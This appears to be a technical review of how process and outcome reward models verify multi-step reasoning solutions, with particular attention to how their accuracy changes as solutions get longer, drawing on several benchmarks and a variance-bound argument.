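In mathematics, where Lee and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels, discriminative PRMs outperformed discriminative ORMs, as they usually do. Across the 14 domains, they no longer did, and the generative ORM was clearly the best of the four model types.

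They suspected that length was part of the reason, so they sorted the solutions into eight groups by number of steps, from 1–2 to 14–162, and measured how well each verifier separated right from wrong answers. The F1 scores of both PRMs fell considerably relative to those of the ORMs as the number of steps grew. The paper reports this result only as curves, which show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

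They also measured the correlation, across domains, between each verifier's gain over majority voting and the average number of steps. It was −0.058 for the discriminative PRM, −0.608 for the generative PRM, 0.316 for the discriminative ORM and 0.399 for the generative ORM.

### The argument that errors grow with length

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* also offers a mathematical explanation. Let $f$ be the true probability that every step is correct and $\hat f$ the product of the PRM's step scores. The log-error of the solution score is the sum of the log-errors of the steps:

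$$\Delta = \log \hat f - \log f = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t.$$

The proof assumes that the step errors vary around their means with an average variance of at least $\sigma^2$. Errors at nearby steps may partly cancel, but only to a limited extent. Their covariance is at least $-\rho$ for steps up to $k$ apart and zero for steps further apart. There are at most $kT$ nearby pairs, so cancellation can remove at most $2k\rho T$ from the total variance. This gives

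$$E[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T,$$

where $\sigma^2$ must be larger than $2k\rho$. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and no cancellation, the mean squared log-error is at least 0.45 for 5 steps and 7.2 for 80. For a generative PRM the bound is higher, because its written check varies from one run to the next.

The contrast with ORMs is weaker than it looks, because the proof assumes that the variance of an ORM's log-error has a limit that doesn't depend on length. The bound also contains the square of the ORM's average error, which the proof allows to grow with length. An ORM may well be less accurate on an 80-step solution than on a five-step one.

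The variance assumption for discriminative PRMs is also less natural than it sounds, because it concerns how scores vary for a fixed solution. A trained discriminative PRM gives the same text the same scores every time, so the variation must come from something else, such as retraining the model.

A large log-error doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong choice either. If a PRM scores every safe step 0.97 when the true probability is 0.999, the log-error of a sound 50-step solution is −1.47. Every other sound 50-step solution has the same error, so their order doesn't change. Only errors that differ between candidates can change a ranking, and even these may do little harm if incorrect solutions also score further below correct ones as they get longer.

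The theorem and the experiments score solutions by different rules. The theorem multiplies the step scores, but Lee and colleagues used the minimum step score when they tested the discriminative PRM. The log-errors of the steps don't add up under the minimum, so the bound doesn't apply to it. For the generative PRM, they used the probability of a "Yes" in its final verdict, which is not the product in the theorem either. They also compared rules for the discriminative PRM on SmolLM3-3B's solutions. With 16 candidates, the minimum reached 60.3%, the product 60.1%, the last step 58.6% and the arithmetic mean 57.8%. The product and the minimum performed almost equally overall, but the results aren't split by length, so we can't tell whether the two decline at the same rate as solutions get longer.

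### What the length results can support

Part of the fall in F1 may be due to length bias. Lee and colleagues counted a solution as correct if it scored above 0.5. Since the minimum step score tends to fall as a solution gains steps, more of the correct solutions drop below 0.5, even if they still outscore the incorrect ones. A lower threshold for long solutions would fix that part of the decline, but not any part caused by scores becoming worse at separating correct solutions from incorrect ones.

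F1 also depends on the share of solutions that are correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones at every length. Its F1 score for recognizing correct solutions is 0.85 if 70% of all solutions are correct, but 0.71 if only 30% are. Majority voting became much less accurate on longer solutions in the 14 domains, so some decline in F1 was to be expected. However, the four verifiers judged the same solutions, so the gap between PRMs and ORMs is better evidence than the decline itself.

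The correlations are weak evidence for discriminative PRMs, since −0.058 is practically zero. With 14 domains, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the generative PRM's does.

Even that correlation has another possible explanation. The generative PRM may have judged long solutions badly because it saw few of them in training. To build the training data for the generative models, Lee and colleagues had a language model check each solution and discarded checks that disagreed with the labels. A check of a long solution has to match more step labels, so fewer long solutions remained. The filter kept 28.0% of solutions for the generative PRM (13.5% in engineering) and 51.1% for the generative ORM. The generative PRM's gain had a correlation of −0.625 with the gap between training and test lengths, nearly the same as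 its correlation with length itself.

An attempt to settle this was inconclusive. Looser filtering raised the share of solutions kept to 45.5%, but the average gap in length fell only from 3.1 to 2.0, still far above the generative ORM's 0.5. Accuracy with 16 candidates rose from 64.3% to 64.8%.

Difficulty can confound any comparison by length, and how much depends on the model that writes the solutions. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's solutions to MATH-500 problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among its fairly short solutions and fell to 44.4% in the longest group. For QwQ and Qwen3, accuracy stayed about the same at every length. A PRM that seems to fail on DeepSeek-R1's longest solutions may therefore be failing because the problems are harder. That explanation is less likely for QwQ.

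### Solutions that recover from an error

Lee and colleagues also suggest that longer solutions have more chances to recover from a mistake, and that PRMs miss these recoveries. They tested this on *ProcessBench* (2024) because people labeled its steps. Solutions with at least one wrong step and a right final answer made up 15.3% of the benchmark, or about 520 of its 3,400 solutions. Half of the benchmark's solutions have right answers by design, so about 31% of those contain at least one wrong step.

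Both kinds of PRM did particularly badly on these solutions. When the base model grew from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, the ORMs improved but the PRMs got worse. The training data is a likely reason. The discriminative PRM learns only from steps up to the first error, and the generative PRM learns to stop checking there, so neither is trained on examples in which a later step corrects the error. The larger model may have learned this pattern better.

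The ORMs might have done well by recognizing the right answer without using the reasoning. To check this, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. Performance dropped significantly, and more for the larger model, so the ORMs were using the steps.

It is less certain whether these solutions recovered. A solution can reach the right answer without correcting a wrong step, for example when two errors cancel, and *ProcessBench* treats such solutions as evidence of flawed reasoning. *OPV* (2025), a paper on verifying long solutions, adds that the benchmark's solutions came from models that don't use extended thinking to reconsider their own work. Many of the 15.3% may therefore contain uncorrected errors. A PRM that rejects these solutions is right about the reasoning, but a test based on final answers counts the rejection as a mistake.

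PRM research in 2026 still uses the assumption behind this behavior. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels a solution as wrong at the first error and at every step after it. A PRM that fits these labels perfectly would still score a repaired solution as wrong at its final step, so switching from the minimum to the last-step rule would not help solutions that recover.

Monte Carlo labels have the opposite problem, since a wrong step gets a good label when the sampled continuations correct it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find successful continuations that explicitly correct the step, so that they no longer count in the step's favor. The resulting labels measure a step's correctness better but predict the final answer less well. This weakens the usual argument for using the last-step rule with Monte Carlo labels.

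### Step scores near the end and further back

Scores near the end of a solution predict its correctness better than earlier ones. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) correlated the step scores of a Qwen PRM with whether each solution was correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. If the scores were calibrated forecasts, those near the end would explain about 25% of the variation in correctness and those ten steps earlier about 14%, the squares of the correlations.

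The correlation was higher on GSM8K and MATH, the kinds of problem the PRM was trained on, than on other problems. This advantage lasted until about 30 steps before the end, where both correlations were similarly low.

Cinquin and colleagues conclude that the PRM becomes less reliable with depth, but they measure distance from the end of the solution, not total length. Ten steps before the end is step 2 of a 12-step solution and step 50 of a 60-step one, so the curve combines early steps of short solutions with late steps of long ones. The scores 30 steps before the end also come only from solutions with more than 30 steps, which are probably harder on average.

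Even a perfect PRM would show some decline, because a score given at step 2 can't reflect a mistake the writer makes at step 9. In their framework, the PRM estimates whether any continuation from a step can succeed. A sound opening therefore deserves a high score even if the solution later goes wrong, which lowers the correlation at early steps.

*MPBench* (2025), a benchmark of problems with text and images, found instead that an error's position can affect two uses of a PRM differently. When models judged whether individual steps were correct, their accuracy depended little on where the error was and sometimes improved at later steps. When they had to find the right path through a problem, their performance generally fell as errors came later. The errors in this benchmark lie between steps 2 and 10, so these results are weak evidence about 50-step solutions.

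The correlations support using this particular PRM's final score as the solution's overall score. The product and the minimum also use earlier scores, which are less closely related to the outcome. Testing whether the last-step rule itself becomes less reliable on long solutions would require comparing the final score's correlation with correctness among solutions of 10, 30 and 60 steps.

### Wrong steps that look plausible

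A PRM that gives wrong steps high scores can't be repaired by adding candidates to the pool. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, published in June 2026, proves this for a verifier that accepts or rejects whole solutions. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are correct and $\alpha$ the share of incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. If it accepts every correct solution, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

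$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}$$

as the pool grows. With 40% of candidates correct and $\alpha = 0.69$, the limit is 49%. If the verifier instead accepts no incorrect solutions but rejects some correct ones, accuracy approaches 100%. The paper concludes that missed errors put a ceiling on accuracy, while false alarms only mean that more samples are needed.

That conclusion is less reassuring for long solutions, which can require a very large number of samples. With the same Qwen PRM error rates, if 40% of candidates are correct and each of the others has one wrong step, the chance that all eight candidates in a pool have a flagged step is 0.3% for 10-step solutions and 52% for 50-step solutions. At 50 steps, a pipeline that rejects flagged candidates would therefore have none left about half the time.

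To reduce overcrediting, the paper proposes PRISM, which trains a PRM on pairs of steps, one correct and one wrong, that follow the same partial solution. Some of the wrong steps come from later in the same solution, so they may be true but appear too early. PRISM cut the share of wrong steps that the Qwen PRM accepted on PRMBench from 69% to 47%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 12.7%.

If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 12.7% means 74% of correct 10-step solutions contain a flagged step, compared with 38% before. These figures overstate the harm to a pipeline that uses the scores themselves rather than flags, and PRISM did improve accuracy in the paper's best-of-N tests. But those tests don't separate solutions by length, so the claim that overcrediting accumulates over long solutions is supported more by argument than by measurement.

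### Evidence on long reasoning traces

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, including dead ends, checks and revisions. Few published studies test PRMs on these traces. The most direct evidence dates from February 2025, and related measurements from 2026 mostly concern agents and language-model judges.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of long traces in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning in which people marked the errors. Annotators judged sections because single steps are too small a unit for such long texts. A PRM flagged a section if the section's score was more than one standard deviation below the average.

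The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, reached an F1 score of 29.2, and its 72-billion-parameter version reached 26.4. Two PRMs from Skywork scored about 3 or less. When given the whole trace and asked to list the errors, GPT-4-turbo scored 40.8.

In these results, scores declined with length mainly for the language models that read whole traces. These models did much worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000, while the PRMs' scores stayed fairly stable. The paper attributes the PRMs' stability to the way they judge one section after another. Their scores were also already low on the shorter traces, so they had less room to fall.

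Even if a PRM's accuracy on each section stays constant, its score for the whole trace can become less reliable as traces get longer, because longer traces give it more chances to raise false alarms. DeltaBench measures whether PRMs find the sections that contain errors, so it doesn't show how often a correct trace outscores an incorrect one.

It does give one reason for caution about the minimum. The section with the lowest score contained an error in 49% of cases for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and in 13% and 9% for two PRMs based on Llama. The minimum would therefore judge about half the traces or more by a section in which people had found no error.

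Newer reasoning models may also make errors that are harder to find. *OPV* reports that most reasoning models it tested as judges scored above 90% F1 at detecting whether a ProcessBench solution contained an error, but most of the open models struggled to locate the error. It argues that models without extended thinking make more elementary mistakes, so good results on their solutions may not carry over to the subtler errors of reasoning models.

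Two studies from 2026 measured how length affects step scoring on records of what agents did. In *AgentProcessBench*, language models judged the steps of agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of the records, the judges' accuracy on single steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and their accuracy at finding the first error by 10.8 to 21.7 points. The second drop is larger, as expected if judging errors accumulate, because a judge finds the first error only if it also passes every step before it.

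*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested how often methods could find the one step that was critical to an agent's failure. Existing methods found it in 35% to 50% of short records but in fewer than 15% of the longest ones. The paper's own method stayed above 20% on the longest records. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because a random guess is right 10% of the time among 10 steps and 2% among 50. Neither study tested a mathematical PRM or an aggregation rule, so they are better evidence of the general difficulty of judging long records than of any particular rate of decline.

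Older benchmarks remain the reference point for PRMs. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (September 2026) cites ProcessBench and DeltaBench as its evidence that even strong PRMs have difficulty finding errors.

### Measuring reliability at each length

Published results do not give a dependable rate at which step scoring becomes less reliable as solutions get longer, so developers have to measure it on solutions from their own pipeline. They can pair a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, with about the same number of steps in each, and measure how often the correct one scores higher at each length. Matching the number of steps keeps the step-count penalty from affecting the result.

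The developer then compares discrimination across length bands, such as 5 to 10 steps and 40 to 60 steps. The comparison is fairest when it uses only problems that supply pairs in both bands, because otherwise the long band will mostly contain harder problems. With one pair from each of 100 problems in each band, a fall from 0.85 to 0.70 would be about 2.6 standard errors, but a fall from 0.85 to 0.80 would be too small to distinguish from chance.

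If discrimination is close to 0.5 in the long band, no length correction will help there. Changing the aggregation rule might help, because the minimum and the product fail for different reasons. The same pairs are also worth scoring with an ORM. When solutions are long and recoveries are frequent, Lee and colleagues recommend a generative ORM, or a discriminative one if computation is limited. In their tests, the generative ORM took 0.0571 seconds per solution and both discriminative models took 0.0005, so a pipeline could reserve the generative ORM for length bands where the PRM does badly.
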